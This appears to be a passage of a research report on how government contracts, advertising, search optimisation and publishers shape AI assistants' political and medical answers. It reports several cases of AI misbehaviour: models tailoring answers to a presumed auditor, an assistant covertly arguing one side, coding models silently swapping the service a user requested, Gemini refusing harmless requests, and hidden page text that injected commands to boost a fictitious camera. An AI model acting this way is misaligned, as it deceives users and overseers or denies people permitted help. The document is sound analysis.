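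The October clause is milder than the earlier drafts, and several critics welcomed it, but *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that they still saw some room for pressure. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that testing for bias was reasonable but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though less easily than under the earlier drafts. The clause also allows the government to suspend a model at any time.

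Vendors have good reason to take the threat of losing federal business seriously. Early in 2026, GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes after the president and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) traces the dispute to what the government could use Anthropic's models for, so it is not an example of punishment for political answers. But other vendors could see how quickly the government would drop a supplier.

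The pressure depends partly on how precise the test is. A vendor that knows the questions can check its answers to them and leave everything else alone. Under the June draft, the government could run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks and reveal those benchmarks only when it used the results against a contractor. If the test is hidden, a vendor is safer softening any answer an official might dislike, much as a Chinese company does under Article 4. The penalties are very different, though, because an American company that fails loses one customer but can still sell to everyone else.

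### Did the answers change?

American companies have started to publish measurements of political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its earlier models, and Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) discussed the announcement alongside the order. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives users' trust as the reason for the work. Keeping users' trust and satisfying the order are both commercial motives, and the announcement cannot show which mattered more.

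Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair requesting help from opposing political perspectives, and used AI models to grade the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96% and GPT-5 89%, according to eWeek's article *Anthropic*. OMB's guidance mentions prompt pairs as an example of what vendors might submit, so procurement gives companies a reason to run such tests and to design them so that their own models pass.

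The best independent comparison over time found little change. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, using the same wording as David Rozado's 2024 tests. They asked each question three times in new conversations and took the most common answer. Among the mainstream assistants, only Grok had moved clearly to the right, and only on one quiz. It came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

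Some models became more reluctant to answer. Gemini refused the quizzes throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. Refusing is an easy way to avoid trouble with either party, but it could equally reflect a view that an AI should not give political opinions. The researchers did this work in the autumn of 2025, before OMB issued its guidance, so it cannot show the effect of the contract terms.

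Later tests, from 2026, cannot easily show a trend. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that The Washington Post found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. If American contracts strongly influenced the lean, one would expect GPT-5.5 to be further right than DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese developer has no such contracts to protect.

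A replication, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, shows that these figures depend heavily on the set-up. Under the newspaper's conditions, 38% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. This fell to 16.7% without the word limit, to 9.3% without any system prompt, and to zero once the replication left out questions on which Democrats and Republicans were not clearly divided. GPT-5.5's figure fell to 15.8%. A model with room for only a sentence or two has to pick an argument, so the newspaper's results partly reflected the word limit.

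Models' answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six leading models all leaned left on three standard tests, but that a cue identifying the user as a conservative Republican shifted the results a great deal. This could make government tests unreliable, because a model that detected a federal auditor might tailor its answers to the auditor's presumed views and still answer everyone else differently.

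So far, there is no good evidence that the order changed the answers of any large company's public model. An agency that dislikes an answer may not need the company to change anything, because it can add its own instructions to the version it uses. The government's chatbot on America.gov may be an example. When it launched on 29 September 2026, it contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it then stopped answering some political questions, though it still debunked other claims Trump had made. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reported that some users got answers and others got refusals. The change led to speculation about political interference, but a routine decision to keep a public information service out of politics would look much the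 same.

### Gemini's historical pictures

A company can also change its answers to protect its reputation, without any government asking. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and senators from the 1800s as people of races and sexes that did not fit the period. The executive order evidently refers to this episode, which it blames on training that put DEI ahead of accuracy.

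Google's senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation that month which gave the same mechanism but a different aim. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but that the tuning failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. A rule that produces a sensible variety of faces for "a doctor" will produce false ones for "an American senator in the 1800s", even if nobody intends it.

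It is still fair to call Google's incentive partly commercial. A company with customers around the world has reason to worry if its image generator draws only white doctors, and Google corrected for that risk without checking enough historical cases. But nobody outside the company has shown how much of the decision came from concern about sales and how much from its staff's convictions.

Within days of the complaints, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It began to restore the feature that August, with a newer image model and at first only for paying users. The error was easy to see and share, so leaving it in place would have cost Google money.

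### Different answers in different languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues argue in an October 2026 study that if companies correct political slant where outsiders check for it, they should do so most thoroughly in English. Checking and adjusting a model's political answers costs money in every language, but regulators, benchmarks and academic audits focus almost entirely on English. A company that weighed the cost against the return would do less of this work in Spanish or French.

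Their results are consistent with the argument but don't confirm it. They gave the 62 statements of the Political Compass test to three OpenAI models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large, four times each in English, Spanish and French. They then compared the five models in pairs, ten in all, by which model was further left on economic questions and which was more liberal on social questions. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order in four or five of the ten pairs, depending on the language and the type of question. Some of those pairs were close together in English, so a small shift was enough to reverse them.

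The broad pattern remained when the researchers had the test independently retranslated, so the original translation does not fully explain it. However, the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, changed with the wording and the choice of test. A claim such as "Mistral is to the left of GPT-5.2" may therefore be true in one language and false in another.

At least three causes could produce these differences. Companies may put less work into some languages, which would be a commercial cause. French speakers may reward different answers than English speakers do, which would also be commercial but would come from customers. Or French web pages may cover taxes and strikes differently from English ones, which would not be a commercial cause. Levy Yeyati and colleagues do not try to choose between these explanations because they could not see what companies spent on each language,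 what text they used for training or who their users were.

Other research counts somewhat against the first. Weeber and colleagues found very few political differences between models' answers in five western European languages. When they trained models on political preferences in English alone, the answers shifted by almost the same amount in all five. If that holds for commercial assistants, changing an assistant's English answers would also change its French and Spanish ones at no extra cost.

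Waight and colleagues demonstrated that state media influences training text, and this influence can also reach the models of companies that have little to gain from it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested, and warned that people in the Chinese diaspora could receive material meant for a domestic audience. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so OpenAI has few Chinese subscribers to protect. Fortune (2026) noted that the research on Chinese propaganda in training data did not show Beijing deliberately manipulating OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A Chinese-language answer from an American assistant may leave out the same protest as one from DeepSeek, even though only DeepSeek would risk its home market by mentioning it.

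## Can outsiders pay to change what AI says?

A political campaign or a business can change an AI assistant's answers without paying the AI company that runs it, by changing the web pages the assistant reads. The AI company earns nothing from this and may not know it is happening. It also has some reason to object, since poor answers could drive users away. With advertisements and government contracts, by contrast, the AI company receives the money and decides what to do in return.

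### How an assistant picks its sources

A model's training text can be months old, so assistants search the web for anything recent. This makes them more accurate about the news, but it also lets a page someone publishes affect their answers within hours.

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, followed this process for 90 days. They collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions, mostly about American internet providers, from the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They then repeated the questions through a channel that reveals ChatGPT's searches. ChatGPT wrote about four search queries per question, considered 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. It cited only pages that the search had returned.

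Website owners cannot see these queries, and ordinary search results are a poor guide to the pages they retrieve. In Chen and Koudas's study, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results, although about half came from websites that did appear there. Jordan Haines, whose team built a tool for political campaigns, sees a closer link, arguing in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* that chatbots "are doing traditional search", so a candidate has to rank well there first. Because owners know that the choice of sources matters but cannot observe how the assistant makes it, consultants can charge for advice.

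Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, breaks the probability that an answer cites a page into three steps:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{search}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{found})$$

Suppose an assistant searches the web for 40% of questions, finds a certain page in 5% of those searches, and cites the page 12% of the times it finds it. The assistant then cites the page in 2.4 of every 1,000 answers. A consultant who makes the assistant 40% more likely to cite the page after finding it adds about one citation per 1,000 answers.

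### How well does optimisation work?

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave generative engine optimisation its name. They took 10,000 questions, gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each, and rewrote one of the five pages in nine different ways. They then measured how much of the answer was based on that page. Their main measure multiplied the length of each sentence by

$$e^{-p/n}$$

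where *p* is the sentence's position and *n* the number of sentences. In a four-sentence answer, the first sentence counts about 2.1 times as much as a last sentence of the same length.

The best method raised the page's share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%, an increase of about 41%. This result is the main basis for the claim that optimisation can raise visibility "by up to 40%", which Martinez says people often repeat as a general promise about ChatGPT. But GPT-3.5 always received the rewritten page, so the experiment tested only the last of the three steps. Gains also came at the expense of other pages, as when one method more than doubled the fifth-ranked page's share but cut the first-ranked page's share by 30%.

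Later tests found less evidence that such services work. Martinez describes a benchmark in which only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant improvement, and none did so for answering questions. The gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same methods. In another test, which included the search stage, rewriting a page's text made a citation about 6% less likely because the system found the page less often. None of the 45 studies showed a lasting effect across several assistants on whether they find a page or on what users do afterwards.

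The strongest evidence that optimisation can work on current assistants came in November. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product on a real website. The versions had the same specifications and nearly the same price, but five had descriptions and reviews rewritten by different optimisation methods. The researchers asked assistants to rank the six. If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. The version rewritten by the most successful method came first 76% of the time in ChatGPT, 68% in Grok and 66% in Gemini. The original text came first in 10% of Gemini's rankings, 2.5% of ChatGPT's and none of Grok's.

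These figures probably overstate what a paying client would get. Kong and colleagues gave the assistants the addresses of all six pages, so the assistants did not have to find them. When ChatGPT received only the address of the brand's main page and had to open the others itself, the winning method's share fell to 46%. The researchers had also tuned this method on ChatGPT's rankings, and three of them had helped invent it. In Gemini, the method came first 82.5% of the time when the pages were in random order but less than 30% of the time in each of two fixed orders, which suggests the Gemini result is fragile.

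Chen and Koudas found little support for common advice about how to earn citations. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one, but the difference disappeared when they compared pages on the same website, because popular websites use such blocks more. Pages that closely matched the questions people asked did receive more citations. Still, all the page characteristics the researchers measured explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among pages on the same website, while how often ChatGPT's search returned a page and how high it ranked the page explained 32%.

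Success also fades quickly. Chen and Koudas divided the 90 days into two-week periods and measured how much of the variation in citations within a website two periods shared. For ChatGPT, this fell from 40% after two weeks to 14% after ten, and for Gemini it fell from 47% to 29%. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) recommends retesting any strategy whenever the model changes. A client who wants to stay in the answers may therefore have to keep paying, which favours those with money. All these tests concerned products and services. A page about a strike in 1934 has fewer new competitors, so it might keep its place for longer.

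### The midterm elections

In October 2026 Reuters described a proposal that Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, had prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, to influence what AI assistants told voters. According to the report, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, Visigent proposed to create hundreds of policy pages and citations across websites that chatbots often cite. It would also buy placements on such sites, post on YouTube and Reddit, and track the chatbots' answers. The campaign would keep changing its material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform.

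Visigent's political work starts at $5,000 a month and can reach $50,000 with paid placements, and its proposal listed a possible success fee of $200,000. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) points out that Reuters did not report that Minogue's campaign had adopted the plan. The campaign did not answer Reuters' questions. Visigent had six campaign clients but would not name them.

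In June the Run for Something Action Fund launched a cheaper option for progressive candidates, CampSight, which Haines's team built. It reports the answers chatbots give voters about a candidate and advises the campaign on how to change them. Smaller campaigns pay between $9 and $250 a month, according to Ifeng's Chinese version of the Reuters report. American Bridge, a liberal group, began publishing its research on Republican candidates in a form that chatbots could easily find. But about six months before the election, NOTUS, a Washington news site, interviewed more than a dozen strategists and found that most groups in both parties had done little of this work.

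People in this business have an interest in making the audience sound large. The table gives the main estimates and who produced them.

| Estimate | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| 650,000 political prompts a week | Evertune, an AI-marketing company, for Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public relations firm |
| At least 16 million voters getting election information from AI | Caucus AI, a company that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates |
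| About 25% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote | Cameron Hickey, head of the National Conference on Citizenship |
| One in five likely voters planned to use AI to research a race | The foundation of the political consultants' trade association |
| 21% of adults had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to decide whom to vote for | AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults |

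The AP-NORC figures are probably the most reliable, since they come from a random sample and the pollster was not selling advice about chatbots. The first two estimates are hard to reconcile. If 16 million voters sent all 650,000 prompts, each would average about one political question every 25 weeks. Either most of them rarely ask, or the two companies counted different things. Caucus AI, for instance, included people who read AI-generated answers on search pages.

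### Did the answers or the votes change?

The best-known success story is about Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat who ran for Missouri's state legislature. A chatbot first recommended his primary opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd acted on a CampSight report by adding questions and answers about himself to his website, and the chatbot then recommended him. The New York Times reported the story in July, and The Straits Times carried it as *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

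The new answers may well have reflected Lloyd's changes, since they connected his personal history to his policies, which he had just explained on the site. The recommendation itself is weaker evidence, because a recommendation can change between two attempts even if nobody has edited anything. In September the Center for Campaign Innovation examined 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 congressional candidates, EconoTimes reported. When researchers repeated a question to the same chatbot, its favourability towards the candidate matched only 66% of the time. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) warns that marketing reports typically rely on a single batch of questions, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to pay a $200,000 success fee.

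The same audit found that candidates' own websites appeared in 55% of answers. Answers that cited a candidate's website were no more favourable to the candidate than other answers, though they could still adopt the campaign's framing. The study for Orchestra also measured citations. According to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, it found that chatbots repeatedly used the detailed, clearly labelled policy pages of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia. The study did not test whether changing those pages would change the answers.

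Caucus AI found in a test that new material on Wikipedia took about 12 minutes to reach a chatbot's answer. This matters because States United found that Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of the links in AI answers to voters' questions. But Wikipedia's volunteers can remove a biased edit, and campaign operatives told NOTUS that the site was already hard for them to change.

None of these studies measured an effect on votes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives some reason to expect a small one. In its field experiment, an assistant covertly argued one side of the debate over a universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. People whose conversations gave it more opportunities to do so did not change their views more than people whose conversations gave it fewer. A well-placed web page would presumably have less effect than an assistant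 instructed to persuade. However, most voters know very little about candidates for a state legislature, so a chatbot that leaves one out could have more effect than one that argues about economics.

### Publishers who block and publishers who sell

Publishers also influence the answers by deciding which AI companies may read their articles. Many block the software that collects web pages, and some sell licences. A licence can let an AI company train on articles, display them in answers, or both. OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Axel Springer, the German publisher that owns *Politico* and *Bild*, covers both. The AI company pays the source for a licence, whereas the source pays for optimisation.

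It is not clear whether a licence leads an assistant to cite a publisher more often. The Center for Campaign Innovation found that the regional press supplied about 30% of the citations in answers about candidates, but this figure does not separate licensed newspapers from the rest. A researcher could count how often an assistant cited an outlet before and after the outlet signed a licence with the assistant's maker, and compare the change with that in assistants whose makers had no licence with it. Without that comparison, a popular newspaper might appear to benefit from its licence when assistants would have cited it anyway.

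There is better evidence that blocking reduces citations. Suzgun and colleagues suggested blocking as a reason some assistants hardly ever cited the BBC. Stocktonia, a Californian news site, reported that blocking made outlets such as the *New York Times* less likely to appear. Amanda Litman, who leads Run for Something, told the site that chatbots cited social media sites such as Facebook far less than Reddit. Haines has found that chatbots rarely use articles behind a paywall and cite local news more than national news.

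The sources that remain open to AI tools could be less reliable on average. Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm that advises clients on this subject, reported in February that far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards were more open to AI tools than centre-left or highly factual ones. Suppose 80 of 100 articles come from reliable outlets and 20 from unreliable ones. If half of the reliable articles and a tenth of the unreliable ones are closed to AI, 40 reliable and 18 unreliable ones remain, and the unreliable share rises from 20% to 31%. State-controlled media without paywalls could gain in the same way. An assistant can offset this by ranking reliable pages higher, and the large share of citations to the regional press suggests that unreliable sites have not come to dominate election answers.

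This kind of slant has commercial causes even though nobody intends it. The newspaper blocks access to protect its subscriptions or to get a better price for a licence, and the AI company decides the licence costs too much. Readers then get an account of the election based on the sources that were free.

### Are the assistants hard to manipulate?

Officials at AI companies told NOTUS that their models are neutral by design and that training makes them resistant to manipulation, including by political actors. Haines partly agrees. In the summer of 2025 his team saw comments from Reddit appear in chatbots' answers the next day, but he told Reuters that his worst fears had not come true in 2026, because models had become good at recognising credible information. A week earlier, in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), he had said that candidates have "an immense amount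 of control, more control than they realize" over the answers. Both statements could be true if the models reject rumours but repeat what a candidate's own website says. Haines helps to sell CampSight, which promises campaigns control of their "AI narrative".

The experiments only partly support the companies' claim. One of the optimisation methods that Kong and colleagues tested allowed invented statistics. All 80 product descriptions it produced contained numbers that the product's specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". On average, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all ranked these descriptions above the honest originals. Kong and colleagues had instructed the models to use only the information on the pages, which made checking harder, but the pages also listed the real specifications.

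Claude resisted this kind of writing much better. It ranked the original first more often than any other version, and ranked the method that had won elsewhere last on average. But Claude received the text directly instead of opening the web pages, so the test does not show how it behaves as a search assistant. Four other models that also received the text directly still favoured the winning method, so this difference alone probably does not explain Claude's result.

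Older attacks used text addressed to the model. In one published demonstration that Martinez describes, such text increased how often a system recommended a fictitious camera, from 34.0% to 59.4%. Companies have changed their products since then, and training can plausibly teach a model to ignore commands hidden in a web page.

Honest but selective material is a harder problem. Martinez proposes four tests for acceptable optimisation: the facts stay true, the evidence is genuine, the page contains no hidden instructions, and the publisher discloses its commercial interest. Hundreds of accurate policy pages on a candidate's own website could pass all four. The same text on a site the campaign had paid might fail the disclosure test, but the assistant could not easily detect the payment.

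Calder Steel could do this with its own history by publishing fifty accurate pages about the wage agreement of 1934 and the clinic it later built. An assistant trained to reject falsehoods would have no reason to reject them. Obscure subjects are probably the most vulnerable. In Chen and Koudas's study, the odds that ChatGPT would name a small software firm were about 40 times higher when a cited third-party page named it, compared with about 4 times higher for large internet providers, which the model had already learned about in training.

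Researchers can study this route without the AI company's cooperation, because anyone can publish two versions of a page and compare the AI's answers, as Kong and colleagues did with invented products. Researchers running the same experiment with an invented strike would have to keep the false history away from ordinary users.

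## Does money distort what AI says about science and medicine?

Commercial distortion should be easier to detect in medicine than in politics, because doctors agree on the right answer to many questions and it is usually clear which company would gain from a wrong one. But AI assistants also make many medical mistakes that favour nobody.

Half the chatbot answers in a *BMJ Open* study were problematic, according to BMJ Group's April 2026 press release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. In February 2025 the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

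The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots are also nearly two years old. According to the press release, 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, which is hard to reconcile with the release's statement that quality did not differ significantly between chatbots. The 29 may include answers that were only somewhat problematic, in which case Grok was slightly worse than average.

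The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Clinics and supplement makers publish a great deal about the last three, so some of the errors may well help to sell their products. But drug companies also earn a lot from vaccines and cancer drugs, and models have more good research on those subjects to learn from, so the results could reflect either commercial influence or the amount of good research available.

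Tests of newer models had better results, although their questions were less hostile. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries* compared answers with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and other preventive care. GPT-5.5 agreed with the panel in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the style of prompt, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 79% to 93%. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a small test on a wrist injury, found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers, half from Copilot and half from Gemini 3.5 Flash. It found none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no answer met its criterion for harmful advice.

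Some of the remaining errors are clearly too inconsistent to reliably serve a drug company's interests. *User Beware* tested six assistants on drug doses for patients with kidney impairment and repeated each prompt. ChatGPT's recommended daily dose varied by 469% on average between repetitions.

### Summaries that claim too much

AI summaries of research often make findings sound broader than they were. One trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses and the 26-week period, and added a safety claim that was not in the trial's conclusion.

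Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people without a number or limit, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When they simply asked for a summary, 89 of Llama 3.3's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's, 46 of DeepSeek's and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. For their headline result, that Llama, ChatGPT and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, they subtracted the original 20 and used three different prompts.

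Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict definition. They marked DeepSeek down for writing that weight-loss surgery "is associated" with less cancer when the abstract had "was associated", a change that would mislead few readers. They also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. Their comparison with human experts is more informative because they applied the same standard to both sets of summaries. For 100 full-length medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'.

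Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made things worse, raising the odds of a broad conclusion by 90%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the text is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds by 76%, but most chatbot users cannot change this setting.

Overgeneralising may have a commercial cause. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones, so preference training teaches models to drop hedges. They did not test this, and Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals even though Anthropic also trains its models on preferences. If they are right, overgeneralising benefits the AI company by satisfying users, but it does not favour any particular drug maker. The models also broadened unfavourable and neutral results. One took a trial in which coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats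 and made the general claim that coffee does not increase them.

### A medical assistant that drug companies pay for

OpenEvidence, an American company founded in 2022, runs an AI assistant that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that two-thirds of American doctors use the assistant and that investors have valued the company at $15 billion. Doctors pay nothing, and the company's income comes from makers of drugs and medical devices, whose advertisements appear beside relevant content. EMARKETER's *OpenEvidence doubles in value as AI heats up physicians’ medical search*, citing The Information, put that income at about $150 million a year when the company was seeking a valuation of $12 billion.

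These advertisements are expensive because they reach doctors who are about to make a decision. Sacra's *OpenEvidence monetizes physician attention* puts their price at $70 to $150 per thousand views, and the price of UpToDate, a rival that hospitals pay for, at about $500 per seat. OpenEvidence reports that about 400,000 physicians consult it daily, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review. Dividing $150 million by that number gives $375 per doctor, so advertisers may be paying about three-quarters as much per doctor as a hospital would pay for UpToDate. On 3 December 2026 the company offered to integrate its product with every American hospital's patient record system for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*), which may increase the number of doctors it can advertise to.

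In its advertising policy, OpenEvidence (2024) promises an "impenetrable separation" between advertisements and answers, and promises to label every advertisement. This separation is much like OpenAI's promise of answer independence, and just as important, since Maier and colleagues confirmed that models usually favour a sponsor when instructed to. The policy also allows "native advertisements" and areas of sponsored content, and the company can change the policy at any time by posting a new version.

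Advertising could influence a prescription even if the AI's answer is independent of it. A doctor who asks about migraine treatments might read a fair comparison and then see an advertisement for one of the drugs. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* points out that medical journal editors have a rule against selling advertisements meant to appear next to editorial content on the same product. EBSCO sells a competing reference tool, but the rule exists and the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. An article in the medical journal *JAMA*, as summarised in Populer's *AI powered CDS in medicine*, calls for strict limits on targeting advertisements by query, but accepts that advertising gives doctors access even when their employers have no subscriptions.

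Outside researchers have tested OpenEvidence's accuracy with fairly good results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 4,979 references in answers to 150 prompts | None confirmed as fabricated |
| Doses for patients with kidney impairment, against published research | 94.3% agreement (ChatGPT 50%, Gemini 27.9%) |
| The same doses, against the drug reference Lexicomp | 72.3% agreement (ChatGPT 41.7%, Gemini 5.7%) |
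| General medical questions | Worse than advanced versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude |

The first result comes from *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which did not check whether the references supported the answers. The next two come from *User Beware*, and the last comes from a study in *Nature Medicine*. OpenEvidence accused that study of bias and "irredeemable" flaws in its methods, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*.

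OpenEvidence has also helped to test its own product. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), the company helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the people who rated the answers. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance, ran it without knowing which model was which, and released all the data. These are good precautions, similar to those drug companies use in their own trials, but they don't remove the company's influence over which questions and raters the study included.

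High accuracy does not rule out a lean towards advertisers, because two drugs may both be reasonable choices and an assistant could still name the sponsor's first. None of the results in the table measures this. A researcher could do so by following an advertised drug and a similar one without advertising. Let *A*₀ and *A*₁ be the shares of answers that recommend the advertised drug before and during its campaign, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ the shares for the other drug. The estimated effect of the campaign is

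$$D = (A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

If recommendations of the advertised drug rise from 40% to 52% while those of the other drug rise from 40% to 47%, the estimated effect of advertising is 5 percentage points. The start of a campaign can be a misleading test, because companies often begin advertising when a regulator approves a drug or a new trial appears, and either event should change recommendations even without advertising. The end of a campaign is a better test, since a company may stop only because its budget has run out.

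### Health advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to some health advertisers in 2026, as Southern reported in August. Under the November version of its rules, OpenAI may approve American advertisers case by case for dental and vision services, dietary supplements, health insurance, hospitals, medical tests, consumer medical devices and a few other categories. The list omits prescription drugs but includes "disease awareness campaigns", which can benefit a company that sells the main drug for a condition even if they don't name the drug.

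The rules exclude advertisements from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. Yet in July Deda found advertisements on 28.69% of about 2,500 healthcare prompts, or roughly 700, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode.

These facts are compatible because Deda used only commercial prompts. A question about which electric toothbrush to buy concerns health but reveals no illness. The 28.69% rate therefore doesn't apply to health conversations in general. If one in ten health conversations were commercial and the rest carried no advertisements, the overall rate would be about 3%.

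Shopping questions can still reveal an illness. Most people who ask for the best glucose monitor presumably have diabetes or look after someone who does, and OpenAI may allow companies to advertise this kind of device. OpenAI's software determines whether such a conversation counts as personal. Researchers could test how it does so by asking the same question with and without the words "I have just been diagnosed with diabetes" and comparing how often an advertisement appears.

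The drug companies that pay for OpenEvidence seem largely absent from Google's consumer AI. *Pharma in Google AI Mode*, by the advertising software company Adthena, examined 50,000 advertisements in August and found none from a major drug manufacturer or leading prescription brand, though Vicks and other brands sold without prescription did appear.

There is also little sign that drug makers' spending on advertisements elsewhere gets them into AI answers. Everything PR reported that a public relations agency ranked 25 drug companies by how often five AI products cited them, and found that spending on consumer advertising did not predict the ranking. The top two, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, make the best-known weight-loss drugs, which people would ask about anyway. The agency used only slightly more than 60 prompts, and it may benefit if clients conclude that advertising is not enough.

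*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of the research, found two studies of commercial influence or repeated brand selection in consumer health, neither of which demonstrated systematic steering. It found clearer evidence elsewhere, including a study in which seven models writing code favoured particular providers and sometimes silently replaced the service the user had asked for.

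An AI model's recommendation can help a company that has paid nothing for it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health recommendations, describes a model as "an unwitting sales representative" for a particular manufacturer, whatever the cause of the recommendation. The cause may hardly matter to the patient, but it does affect the choice of remedy, because a ban on advertising would not change a recommendation that the model learned from its training text.

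### When industry pays for the evidence

Industry money can also influence medical answers through the research that assistants use. OpenEvidence draws on the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *JAMA* journals, the Cochrane reviews and other respected sources, according to Open Pharma's *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*. Drug companies pay for many of the trials in such journals. This often benefits patients, because nobody else would fund those trials, but it gives companies some control over which results appear and how the articles describe them.

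*Generics in science communication* (2026) warns that models may not correct for publication bias, the tendency of studies that find no effect to go unreported. Suppose a company runs ten trials of a drug and three show a benefit. If it publishes those three and only two of the others, an assistant that accurately summarises the published trials will report success in three out of five, when the true figure is three out of ten.

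Paywalls may add to the problem. According to the *BMJ Open* study, chatbots typically draw on scientific articles that are free to read, which make up only 30% to 50% of published studies. A company that pays a journal to make its trial free could therefore reach more assistants than a university that leaves an equally good trial behind a paywall.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the best experiment on this route, tested whether models are misled by "spin", the researchers' term for wording that presents a trial more favourably than its results justify. In an earlier sample of trials that had not shown a significant effect on their main outcome, about 60% of abstracts contained spin. The experiment used 30 abstracts of cancer trials with no significant main result, each in a version with spin and a version that other researchers had rewritten without it.

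In one pair of abstracts, patients on treatment A went a median of 5.4 months before their cancer progressed, compared with 3.4 months on treatment B, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The original abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, while the rewritten one concluded that A was not more effective than B.

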